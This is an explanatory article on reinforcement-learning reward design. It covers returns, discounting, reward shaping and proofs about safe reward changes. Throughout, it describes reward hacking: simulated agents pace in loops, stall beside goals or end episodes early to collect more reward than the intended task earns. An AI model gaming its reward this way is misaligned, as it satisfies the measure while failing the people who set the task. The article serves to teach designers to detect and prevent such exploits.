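# How Reward Designers Account for Total Reward, and How Agents Exploit It When They Do Not

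## Rewards, returns and the designer's task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the correct ones. After each action on its *environment*, the agent receives a number called a *reward*, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts towards whatever earns more total reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robot arms, simulated cars and language models this way, and in every case somebody first had to decide what earns a reward and how much. This decision is difficult largely because the designer has to consider how rewards add up over a series of actions.

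### A robot crosses a room

Suppose a robot has to get from the door of a room to a charging dock by the far wall, and the floor is divided into squares. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are steps to neighbouring squares. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always step towards the dock" or "step at random", and learning means changing the policy. One run of the task is an *episode*. It begins at the door and ends when the robot reaches the dock, which makes the dock a *terminal state*, or when a *time limit* of, say, a hundred steps runs out. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is its *trajectory*.

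The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number for each step, depending on the state and the action. Suppose the designer sets −1 for every step that leaves the robot out on the floor and +10 for the step onto the dock. A robot that arrives on its fourth step receives −1, −1, −1 and +10. Training pushes the policy towards a larger sum of these numbers, the *return*:

G = Σ γᵗ rₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

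Here rₜ is the reward at step t, counting from zero, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the robot's return is −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7. With γ = 0.9, it is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58, because the +10 comes after three steps of delay and is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729. A robot that arrives on its sixth step gets a return of 5 with γ = 1 and about 1.81 with γ = 0.9, so the direct route has the higher return in both cases.

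The discount factor keeps the return finite when a task has no end, and it favours quick success, as Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen, a small gap but enough to make the faster policy better. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. On that reading, an agent with γ = 0.95 that acts ten times a second looks about two seconds ahead. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, and Murphy calls it completely myopic.

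One policy can produce many trajectories because chance usually plays a part, for example when the floor is slippery or the policy picks some moves at random. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories. Any reward function therefore ranks all possible policies from best to worst, but the designer might rank them differently. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

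The designer needs a separate measure of what they want, called the *task metric*. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, write it as a function M that scores a whole trajectory. M might be 1 if the robot reached the dock and 0 otherwise. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on writing reward functions with the help of language models, uses this separation between reward and task metric to define the designer's job, following a 2010 formulation. The definition has four parts: an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning algorithm, and a "fitness function" that scores the finished policy on the task. The designer has to find the candidate that, after training, produces the policy with the highest fitness score.

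Under that definition, the quality of a reward function depends on one particular learner. Knox and colleagues prefer to judge the reward function by itself, regardless of the learning algorithm. A reward function is *valid* in this stricter sense if its optimal policy does as well on the task metric as the policy the designer intended. The two standards can give different results because a weak learner may settle on decent behaviour under a reward function whose optimal policy is absurd. The fault then stays hidden until someone trains a stronger learner on the same function.

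### Why designers do not simply reward success

The obvious way to get a valid reward function is to use the task metric itself, giving the agent 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else. This reward is *sparse* because the agent gets it only for the outcome. It is faithful because no policy can score well without doing the task, although with γ = 1 it gives the robot no reason to reach the dock quickly. However, a robot stepping at random may not reach the dock within a hundred steps, and an agent that has received only zeros cannot tell a good move from a bad one.

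A sparse reward has two drawbacks for the learner: few behaviours earn it, and it comes late. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated the two in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Their agent picks a sequence of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending up close to a target. The strength of the learning signal depends on the chance that an attempt, with its random exploratory noise, lands on the target. That chance falls like the tail of a bell curve as the agent's typical endpoint gets further from the target. An agent that starts far away therefore gets almost no information about which way to shift, and its learning time grows exponentially with the square of its starting error. By their formula, if distance is measured in a unit that combines the size of the target with the spread of the exploratory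 noise, an agent that starts five units away needs roughly fifty times as long as one that starts four units away. Learning time also rises exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions.

It does not rise with the number of time steps. Late reward only adds a second phase, in which an agent that already hits the target straightens its path there. This result is surprising, and the model may understate the effect of delay. The agent chooses all its velocities at the start, and it learns the velocity for each time step separately, which Vastola and Rajan themselves call unrealistic. Delay may well be a bigger problem for a robot that has to react as it moves.

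Designers worry about delayed rewards. Knox and colleagues note that much of the value of a car journey comes from reaching the destination, and that after a drive of minutes or hours it is hard to work out which steering decisions deserve credit. They give this as one reason designers of driving agents are tempted to add rewards along the way.

A reward function that gives reward at many steps is *dense*. For the robot, the designer might subtract the distance to the dock at every step, so that each move towards it immediately improves the reward. *Reward shaping* is the practice of adding reward to guide learning rather than to measure the outcome, so that the agent trains on the sum of a true reward and a shaping reward. Not every dense reward is shaping, since a charge for electricity at each step measures something the owner pays for. In practice, as Knox and colleagues admit, shaping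 is hard to distinguish from true reward when nobody has written down what the true reward is.

Dense rewards speed up learning, but they vary a lot in quality. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compared two equally dense reward functions. The first came from a computer search and had a separate reward for every state. The second left almost no gap between the value of the best action and the values of the alternatives, and it did much worse. In the first, all the intermediate rewards were negative, which kept the agent from preferring them to the goal.

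A reward that speeds up learning can also produce a worse final policy. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target, using three reward functions and thirty training runs for each. The first, a distance reward, subtracted the distance to the target at every step and added 1 for each step inside it. The second gave only the +1. The third gave −1 at every step until the fingertip came almost to rest on the target, which ended the episode. (Vasan and colleagues count the third as extremely sparse because the reward never varies, so the agent can learn only from the length of the episode.) The distance reward produced the fastest learning and the constant −1 the slowest. But the finished policies trained on −1 reached the target about three times as fast as the distance-trained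 policies on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, they also collected more of the distance reward than the policies trained on it.

The three set-ups also differed in when an episode ended and what counted as reaching the goal, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to reward density. The constant reward worked only where the untrained arm reached the goal by chance often enough. Vasan and colleagues used ten hits in 20,000 steps as their working threshold, adjusted the time limits to reach it, and then trained four real robots from camera images in two to three hours each. A sparse reward can therefore work, and a designer can count how often an untrained policy succeeds before deciding whether to add anything to the reward.

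### What to achieve, and how

The best-known advice on reward design comes from the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. In a passage quoted by Booth and colleagues, Sutton and Barto write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program, for example, should get its reward for winning. If it also gets some for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces and lose. Knox and colleagues find nearly the same rule in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. They also report Sutton and Barto's suggestion that a designer who knows something useful about how to do the task should put that knowledge into the agent's initial policy, or into its initial estimates of the return from each state, rather than into the reward.

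Few designers follow the advice, and the textbook itself contains an exception. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto make one of their example agents explore by adding a bonus to its reward, which grows with the square root of the time since the agent last tried an action. The bonus rewards a way of learning and has no bearing on what the agent is meant to achieve. It is probably harmless there, but it shows how natural it is to design rewards this way, even for people who have published arguments against it.

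### A grade or an amount

A designer who rewards moments along the way has to give each one a number, and the easy way to choose it is to ask how good the moment is. For the robot, this might give 0 at the door, 0.5 in the middle of the room and 1 at the dock. These numbers rank the squares correctly, but the agent adds them up. It can collect nearly 50 by staying in the middle of the room for a hundred steps, whereas reaching the dock earns it 1 and ends the episode.

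Setting rewards by how good each state or action looks by itself, without working out the return, is *myopic reward design*. The designer treats reward as a grade for each moment, but the agent is trained to collect as much of it as possible over time. Such a design would suit a myopic agent, one with γ = 0, but hardly anybody trains those. Booth and colleagues watched experts write a reward function and found that most of them graded moments in this way. They attribute the mistakes they saw mainly to the mismatch between this grading and how agents are trained. The next questions are how often designers do consider the return, and what trained agents do when something other than the task earns the highest return.

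The second of these is a case of *reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, in which an agent gets high reward without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups: those where the reward function rewards the wrong thing, and those where the reward function may be reasonable but a bug or missing rule in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge. Myopic design belongs to the first group, so the remedy is to change what earns reward, whereas a bug requires repairs to the environment.

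Strange behaviour in a trained agent does not prove that the reward function is at fault, because the agent may have failed to maximise its total reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, demonstrates this with an agent that moves about a grid containing a goal and some pits. The experimenters gave the agent a positive reward for falling into a pit. At +5 it learned to head for a pit, but an exact calculation showed that pits become the best choice only above a reward of about 7.77. The agent had taken a shortcut and missed a higher return elsewhere, which the researchers at first misread as reward hacking. At +20 the reward function was at fault, because the optimal policy ends in the nearest pit, and the agent found that policy in all ten training runs.

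Designers usually cannot compute the optimal policy outside a toy grid, but they can run a partial test by comparing the returns of the intended and learned behaviours under the reward function as written. If the learned behaviour has the higher return, the reward function is at fault and a better learning algorithm will not help. If the intended behaviour has the higher return, the agent has failed to find the best policy, though some third behaviour that nobody has thought of could still have a higher return than either. The test requires a score separate from the reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, accordingly recommends logging the real task metrics separately throughout training.

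The evidence on designers comes from observations of experts at work, experiments with lay people and audits of published reward functions. The evidence on agents includes mathematical results about which behaviour a sum of rewards favours, recorded cases of reward hacking, and studies of language-model training. Researchers have more recently tested reward functions written by language models, and tools meant to help people compare returns before training.

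## How adding up rewards changes which behaviour is best

Suppose the robot's dock is ten steps away, and the designer gives +1 for each step towards it, 0 for each step away, and a further +20 for arrival. Progress earns more than retreat, and arrival earns most of all, but the best policy depends on how these rewards add up over time. Depending on the totals, the robot may do better by pacing up and down, standing still, or ending the episode as fast as possible than by going to the dock.

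### Pacing back and forth

Suppose an episode lasts at most 200 steps and γ = 1. Walking straight to the dock earns 10 + 20 = 30. A robot that keeps stepping forward and then back until time runs out takes 100 forward steps and earns 100. Its two-step lap is a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of states that returns the agent to its starting state with a net gain in reward, here +1 per lap. The highest possible return is 125, which the robot gets by pacing for 190 steps to earn 95, then walking to the dock in the last ten steps to earn another 30.

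Without a time limit, the lap's return grows forever, so no arrival bonus can match it. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Discounting makes the lap's value finite, but it can still be large. They estimate that a loop averaging 0.5 per step, as this lap does, is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99.

The effect of γ is easiest to see when the robot stands one step from the dock. Finishing earns 1 + 20 = 21 at once. Stepping back and pacing from then on earns

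0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²),

which is 9.7 at γ = 0.95 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. The two options are equal at a γ of about 0.976. Below that value the robot should finish, and above it the robot should pace.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) analyses the case with no arrival bonus, where the last step earns the same as any other forward step. In that case, looping is the better behaviour from γ = 0.618 upwards. The bonus of 20 raises this threshold considerably, but looping is still better at 0.99, a standard setting.

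*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compares two routes through a world with three states (a start, a middle and a goal). One goes directly to the goal, and the other goes back to the start once before finishing. At γ = 0.99, the longer route earns more total reward unless the step onto the goal earns about fifty times as much as the first step. The paper's rewards come from adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for moves that look like the expert's. In the paper's example, the step onto the goal earns only about 1.6 times as much as the first step, so by going back to the start, an agent could collect more reward than the expert it was supposed to copy.

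The robot's loop is no longer the best behaviour if each step away from the dock earns a reward of −1. The rewards in a lap then sum to zero before discounting. For a robot one step from the dock, pacing for ever is worth −1 + γ − γ² + … = −1/(1 + γ), which is negative for every γ, so finishing is better even without a bonus. Potential-based shaping, covered in its own section below, extends this fix to every loop in an environment.

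### Standing beside the goal

The agent does not need a loop if a single state pays well enough. Suppose the designer gives +1 for every step the robot spends beside the dock, as encouragement, and +10 for docking, which ends the episode. Staying beside the dock for ever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the return from never docking is 100, ten times the reward for docking. At γ = 0.9 it is 10, so the robot earns the same return whether it docks at once, after fifty steps or never. As γ rises past 0.9, the best behaviour changes from docking at once to never docking.

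Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general form of this break-even point. Suppose that every step in a deterministic environment earns the same positive reward r, and that ending the episode is worth V. Longer trajectories have higher returns if V is below r/(1 − γ), and shorter ones do if V is above it. Yin and colleagues took the undiscounted sum of step rewards as the true aim, which for positive rewards means lasting as long as possible, so they advise lowering V until the discounted return also favours longer trajectories. A designer who wants the robot to dock instead needs a docking reward above r/(1 − γ).

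A time limit has a similar effect. With γ = 1 and a limit of T steps, staying beside the dock throughout earns T, so it beats docking immediately once the limit exceeds ten steps. The two thresholds match closely because 1 − γ can be read, as Murphy does, as the chance of stopping at each step. On that reading, an interaction with γ = 0.99 lasts a hundred steps on average and earns 100 at +1 per step.

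### Ending the episode early

One obvious way to discourage stalling is to give a reward of −1 at every step. Suppose the dock is thirty steps away and gives +5, while a pit one step from the start gives −10 and ends the episode. Walking to the dock returns −30 + 5 = −25, and falling into the pit returns −1 − 10 = −11. The best policy is therefore to fall into the pit, even though it is the worst state on the floor.

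The result depends on how far the robot starts from the dock. At ten steps, walking there returns −5, much more than entering the pit. At sixteen steps, the two returns are equal. A designer who tested only short routes would see the robot behave perfectly, but under the same reward function it would enter the pit if it started more than sixteen steps away.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes the same incentive in simulated balancing tasks, where an episode ends as soon as the body leaves a permitted region. When every step is penalized, ending the episode quickly can be a good strategy. The paper suggests either penalizing the final step or adding an "alive bonus" for every step that does not end the episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) similarly warns about heavy step penalties in environments where an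 episode can end in several ways.

Either repair has to be the right size. The pit's penalty would have to exceed 24 to make the thirty-step walk worthwhile, and 54 if the dock were sixty steps away. In general, it has to outweigh the total penalty for the longest walk the robot may need to make. An alive bonus has to be large enough to make the pit unattractive, but not so large that the robot starts stalling again.

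### Adding a constant to every reward

An alive bonus adds a roughly constant amount to every reward. This preserves the differences between rewards, but it can change which policy is best. Adding c to every step raises the undiscounted return of a trajectory with L steps by cL. If all trajectories have the same length, every return rises by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The ranking also stays the same in a task that never ends, where the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to every discounted return. If the agent can affect the length, a positive constant favours longer trajectories and a negative one favours shorter ones.

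The robot with the pit shows how much this can matter. The table gives undiscounted returns with a limit of 200 steps.

| Added to every step | Walk to the dock (30 steps) | Fall into the pit (1 step) | Stand still (200 steps) | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | −11 | −200 | pit |
| +1 | 5 | −10 | 0 | dock |
| +2 | 35 | −9 | 200 | standing still |

Any constant between about 0.48 and 1 makes the direct walk the best policy. Below that range, going into the pit is best. At exactly 1, each step on the open floor gives zero reward, so the robot gains nothing by arriving sooner. Above 1, each of those steps gives a positive reward, so the robot gains by delaying its arrival.

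Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, state that adding the same number to every reward is harmless if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Ordinary tasks with a goal or failure state do not meet this condition. In Knox's example, an undiscounted grid, an action towards the goal earns 1 and any other action earns 0. The return is the number of actions towards the goal, and an agent can take more of those by never reaching it. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives 0 for an action towards the goal and −1 for any other. The return is then minus the number of wrong moves, so the best policy goes straight to the goal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, by contrast, never changes the best policy.

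The constant matters because it is added only while the episode lasts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and may be able to end its own existence. They proved that with rewards between 0 and 1 the agent avoids any action certain to end it, and that with negative rewards, as after a shift to the range from −1 to 0, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Ending is worth 0 in both cases, which is the lowest value on the first scale and the highest on the second. The shift would not change which behaviour is best if the designer treated the agent as staying in the terminal state for ever and added the constant there too. Kostrikov and colleagues note that many imitation-learning methods instead implicitly assign zero reward there.

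Sometimes nobody chooses the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a model learned from people's comparisons of behaviour and then used as a reward function. Adding the same constant to every learned value doesn't change how well the values fit the comparisons, so the comparisons don't determine the constant, even though it may decide whether ending an episode is desirable. One solution is to treat each finished episode as continuing forever in its terminal state and earning 0 at every step, so that the learned values are measured against a fixed zero.

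In one part of their experiment, Jena and colleagues isolated the effect by training agents in five small grid worlds on a constant reward of about +0.69 or −0.69 per step, whatever the agent did. With the positive constant, no agent completed its task in any world. With the negative constant, agents succeeded every time in an empty room whose only exit was the goal, although the reward contained no information about the task. They succeeded in 25 per cent of trials when they first had to fetch a key and unlock a door. They never succeeded in a room where the task was to open a red door and then a blue one, but where opening the blue door ended the episode whether or not the red one was open. The experiment was small, with three training runs per setting and twenty test episodes for each, but it shows that ordinary learners find these unintended optima, at least in worlds of this size.

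### The discount factor

A lower γ helps in all three of the robot's situations. It makes pacing and stalling less valuable, and it removes the robot's reason to choose the pit. At γ = 0.9 the thirty-step walk is worth about −9.3, because most of its penalties come too late to count for much, while the pit is still worth −11. The two are equal near γ = 0.92. A designer might conclude from these cases that short-sighted agents are the safe choice.

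*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the opposite effect. Six squares in a row are numbered 0 to 5, the goal is square 5, and each move costs one more than the number of the square the agent is on. Walking from square 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall at square 0 costs 1 per step forever, so without discounting its total cost is infinite. At γ = 0.9, pushing forever costs 10 and walking costs about 11.4, so the best policy never leaves square 0. Walking has the lower total cost only when γ is above roughly 0.916. Georgiev and colleagues also prove that wherever an agent can go round a cycle instead of reaching a goal, some combination of positive costs and discount factor makes it optimal never to reach the goal.

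Raising γ towards 1 fixes that example, but Yin and colleagues constructed one in which it does not help. Their agent loses 1 on moving from a first state to a second, and from there it can either leave, for another −1, or return to the first state for a reward equal to γ. Without discounting, each lap loses 1 − γ, so the total falls without limit if the agent circles forever. With discounting, circling forever is worth −1 and leaving is worth −1 − γ, so circling scores higher for every γ between 0 and 1. The example is contrived, since a designer would have to set a reward equal to the discount factor, but it shows that pushing γ as high as training allows is not a reliable general fix.

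Knox and Stone tested how γ affects behaviour when the reward function stays fixed. They used nineteen reward functions, each modelling the feedback one person had given a learning agent. The task was mountain car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained agents on each reward function at fifteen values of γ and ended every episode after at most 400 steps. The agents got the worst possible task score on all nineteen reward functions at γ = 1, and on eighteen at γ = 0.99. They had still learned to collect reward, getting more per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0 on every reward function. The five agents that Knox and Stone watched were going round in circuits. However, the people had given their feedback to an agent with γ = 0 and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

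To judge how far ahead a given γ makes an agent look, Knox recommends calculating how long a reward takes to shrink to a tenth of its value. For a driving agent that acts ten times a second, this takes about 2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and 230 seconds at 0.999. At γ = 0.99, a reward for arriving one minute from now keeps only about 0.25% of its value, so steady rewards along the way will easily outweigh it.

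Knox also distinguishes two discount factors that designers tend to confuse. One is part of the task definition and determines how policies rank, while the other is a setting of the learning algorithm, usually at most 0.99, that keeps training stable. Knox advises leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that ends. This makes returns easier to interpret, but the designer then has to check both the undiscounted and discounted sums of reward, because the agent still trains with the algorithm's discount factor.

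### The time limit

A time limit can be part of the task, as in a football match, or serve only to restart training every so often. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the best behaviour differs between the two cases and may also depend on how much time remains.

The simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to the second for +1. The second is a trap that gives a reward of -1 per step until the episode ends. The best policy is to stay until the last moment and then jump. An agent that does not know the time cannot follow this policy, and does best by never jumping. Similarly, the robot that paces for 190 steps and then docks for a return of 125 needs to know the time, and would otherwise have to use a cruder policy.

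A second example is a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. The best policy heads for a goal only when it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. With the same reward function but no step limit, the best policy heads for the 50.

If the time limit exists only for training, the learner should still count the reward it could earn after a time-out. Pardo and colleagues have it add its own estimate of the future return at the cut-off instead of zero. They tested this on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. When the robot was trained to maximise its return within a fixed period and could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, because falling then lost it no later reward. With the estimate added, it learned to hop for at least a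 million steps after training on episodes of 200 steps.

The designer's calculation also depends on how the training code treats a time-out. If a time-out counts as an ending, pacing for 200 steps earns a total reward of 100 at γ = 1. If it counts as an interruption, the 200-step limit no longer affects the calculation, and γ alone determines whether pacing is the better strategy.

### Comparing whole trajectories

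In every row of the table, the rewards correctly rank the dock above the open floor and the floor above the pit, yet the three rows have three different best policies. With +1 beside the dock and +10 for docking, the robot docks at γ = 0.85 but never docks at γ = 0.95, even though the ranking is the same. The best policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, the number of steps the agent can spend in each state, the discount factor and the time limit, and a ranking of states includes none of these. A designer who checks only the ranking can therefore miss that the best policy is not the intended one.

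Designers can usefully rank whole trajectories. Knox suggests taking two trajectories, one clearly better than the other, and calculating the return of each. Suppose a car earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes returns +3, while staying parked returns 0. The reward function is wrong because it gives the crash a higher return, although anyone would prefer the parked car.

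For a task with a goal, the designer should compare the intended trajectory with the best alternative they can find. This could be following the loop that gains the most reward per lap, standing still where the reward is highest, going to the nearest state that ends the episode, or reaching the goal late after looping or standing still. The designer should calculate both returns with the γ and time limit that the learner will use, from distant starts as well as near ones.

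A designer who checks only the first rival behaviour that comes to mind can miss one that earns more. In the pacing example, walking straight to the dock earns 30 and pacing earns 100, so the designer might raise the arrival bonus from 20 to 100. Walking straight then earns 110, which beats pacing alone, but a robot that paces for 190 steps and docks on the last one earns 205.

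## What can be proved about safe changes to a reward

Comparing trajectories can reveal flaws in a reward function but cannot prove that it has none. Some changes to a reward function are provably safe, meaning that they don't change which policies are optimal. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change, though it gives no new guidance to an agent that hasn't learned what to do. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a reward at every step is also safe, provided the added rewards take one particular form.

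The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. The potentials can be the same grades that a myopic designer would give, but the agent receives only the change in grade.

### The proof

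Take any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … with return G under the original reward. Its return with shaping is

G′ = Σ γᵗ [rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)].

Splitting the bracket into its three parts gives

G′ = Σ γᵗrₜ + Σ γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ).

The first sum is G. Written out, the second and third sums are

γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + γ³Φ(s₃) + …

Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + γ³Φ(s₃) + …

They differ only in the term Φ(s₀), so subtracting one from the other leaves

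G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every trajectory from that start by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same holds for expected returns. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) presents this version of the argument for tasks that never end, with γ below 1.

The original proof works on one state at a time. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. This holds for the values under any policy, so a policy close to optimal with shaping is equally close without it. That matters in practice because trained agents seldom reach the exact optimum.

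### What happens to a loop

In Klassen's example, a bicycle moves along a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move onto the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so riding forward and back adds 1 to the total each time. With γ = 1 and no time limit, the bicycle gets more total reward by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

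If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The lap totals −2, the same as two moves without shaping.

With γ below 1 the cancellation is harder to see. Suppose the agent goes from a state with potential a to one with potential b and back. The shaping rewards for the lap are

(γb − a) + γ(γa − b) = −(1 − γ²)a.

The potential b cancels, so the lap gains nothing from visiting a more promising state. A term proportional to a remains, but it gives a robot no reason to stay away from its dock. If the potential is minus the distance to the dock and γ = 0.99, a robot standing still ten steps away earns 0.1 in shaping at every step, for a discounted total of 10 if it stays forever. Walking to the dock also earns exactly 10 in shaping.

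Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any shaping reward without the potential-based form changes the optimal policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use another form safely, but without a general guarantee.

The theorem allows any potential, even a useless one. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because every state would then have a shaped value of zero and learning would be easy. Designers do not know those values before training, so they approximate them. In a grid where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get roughly the number of moves still needed, and used the negative of that number as one of their potentials. For simple learners that keep a table of estimated returns, shaping with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the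 initial estimates, so shaping is one way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge in those estimates.

### Conditions that practice often breaks

The proof above assumed a trajectory without an end. If an episode stops after N steps, the last potential has nothing to cancel against, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

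The extra term depends on where the agent finishes, which the agent can influence. In Grześ's counterexample, an agent chooses between a goal that earns 0 and has potential 1,000 and a goal that earns 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the goal that earns 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Setting the final shaping reward to zero, as Grześ had earlier proposed, is not enough, because the potentials of the states just before the goals can cause the same trouble. The correct rule may look perverse because it can penalize the robot for reaching the dock. If the potential rises from 0 at the door to 9 beside the dock, the robot gets a shaping reward of −9 for stepping onto the dock, which cancels the 9 it collected on the way. Using minus the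 distance to the dock as the potential avoids this penalty, since the dock's potential is then already zero.

A time limit can also end an episode in any state. Grześ's rule then applies to the state the agent is in, for that episode only. This correction is unnecessary if the learner adds its estimate of the future return at a time-out, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, because an accurate estimate already includes the effect of shaping.

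The rule for terminal states also explains why adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. A bonus of c per step is potential-based shaping with the same potential, −c/(1 − γ), in every state. The guarantee requires the terminal state to have potential zero, so the bonus on the final step must be c/(1 − γ) instead of c. At γ = 0.99, an alive bonus of 1 is harmless only if the bonus on the final step is 100.

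The γ in the shaping formula also has to match the one the learner uses. Designers can easily leave it out and reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose the square beside the dock has potential 100, the dock has potential 0 and docking earns 50. At γ = 0.99 with the plain difference, docking is worth 50 − 100 = −50 and standing still is worth 0, so the robot never docks. With the correct formula, docking is still worth −50, but standing still earns 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 per step, a discounted total of −100. Docking is then better by 50, as it was without shaping.

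The last condition concerns comparisons between trajectories with different starts. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, in tasks without an end, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two sets of trajectories if and only if both have the same distribution of start states. Shaping subtracts the starting potential from each return, so if the distributions differ, some potential will reverse the order. Suppose one run starts at potential −10 and returns 5, while another starts at −2 and returns 7. With shaping, they return 15 and 9. This can mislead a person who ranks recorded runs by their shaped return, but not the agent, which only compares futures from its current state. Muslimani and colleagues needed the result for a measure of how well a reward function agrees with human rankings.

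### A wrong base reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even when that policy is absurd, and a good potential only helps the agent learn it sooner. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the robot still gets 14 more total reward by falling into the pit than by walking thirty steps to the dock.

The guarantee also requires a base reward that the designer is willing to defend, because without one, shaping has no original optimal policy to preserve.

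### When a proxy can be hacked

Most reward functions in use are *proxies*, which leave out or simplify part of what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a better score on the proxy can go with a worse result on the true reward. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

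where J₁ and J₂ are expected returns under the two functions. A tie under one function does not count. This is a stricter test than validity, which concerns only the optimal policy. A proxy can have the right optimal policy and still rank two mediocre policies the wrong way round, and a learner may pass through both.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it misses some differences between outcomes but never reverses their true ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. It can also be safe to ignore differences in how much the rooms are worth. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each never reverses the true ranking.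 If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

These proxies are safe only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, it could clean the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0. The true values are 0.5 and 1, which reverses the order, so the proxy and the true reward are now a hackable pair.

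Skalse and colleagues proved that in every finite environment, when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two functions gives all policies the same return. Positive rescaling and potential-based shaping are safe because they preserve the whole ranking. Except in the equal-return case, leaving something out of the reward makes the proxy hackable if it changes the ranking at all.

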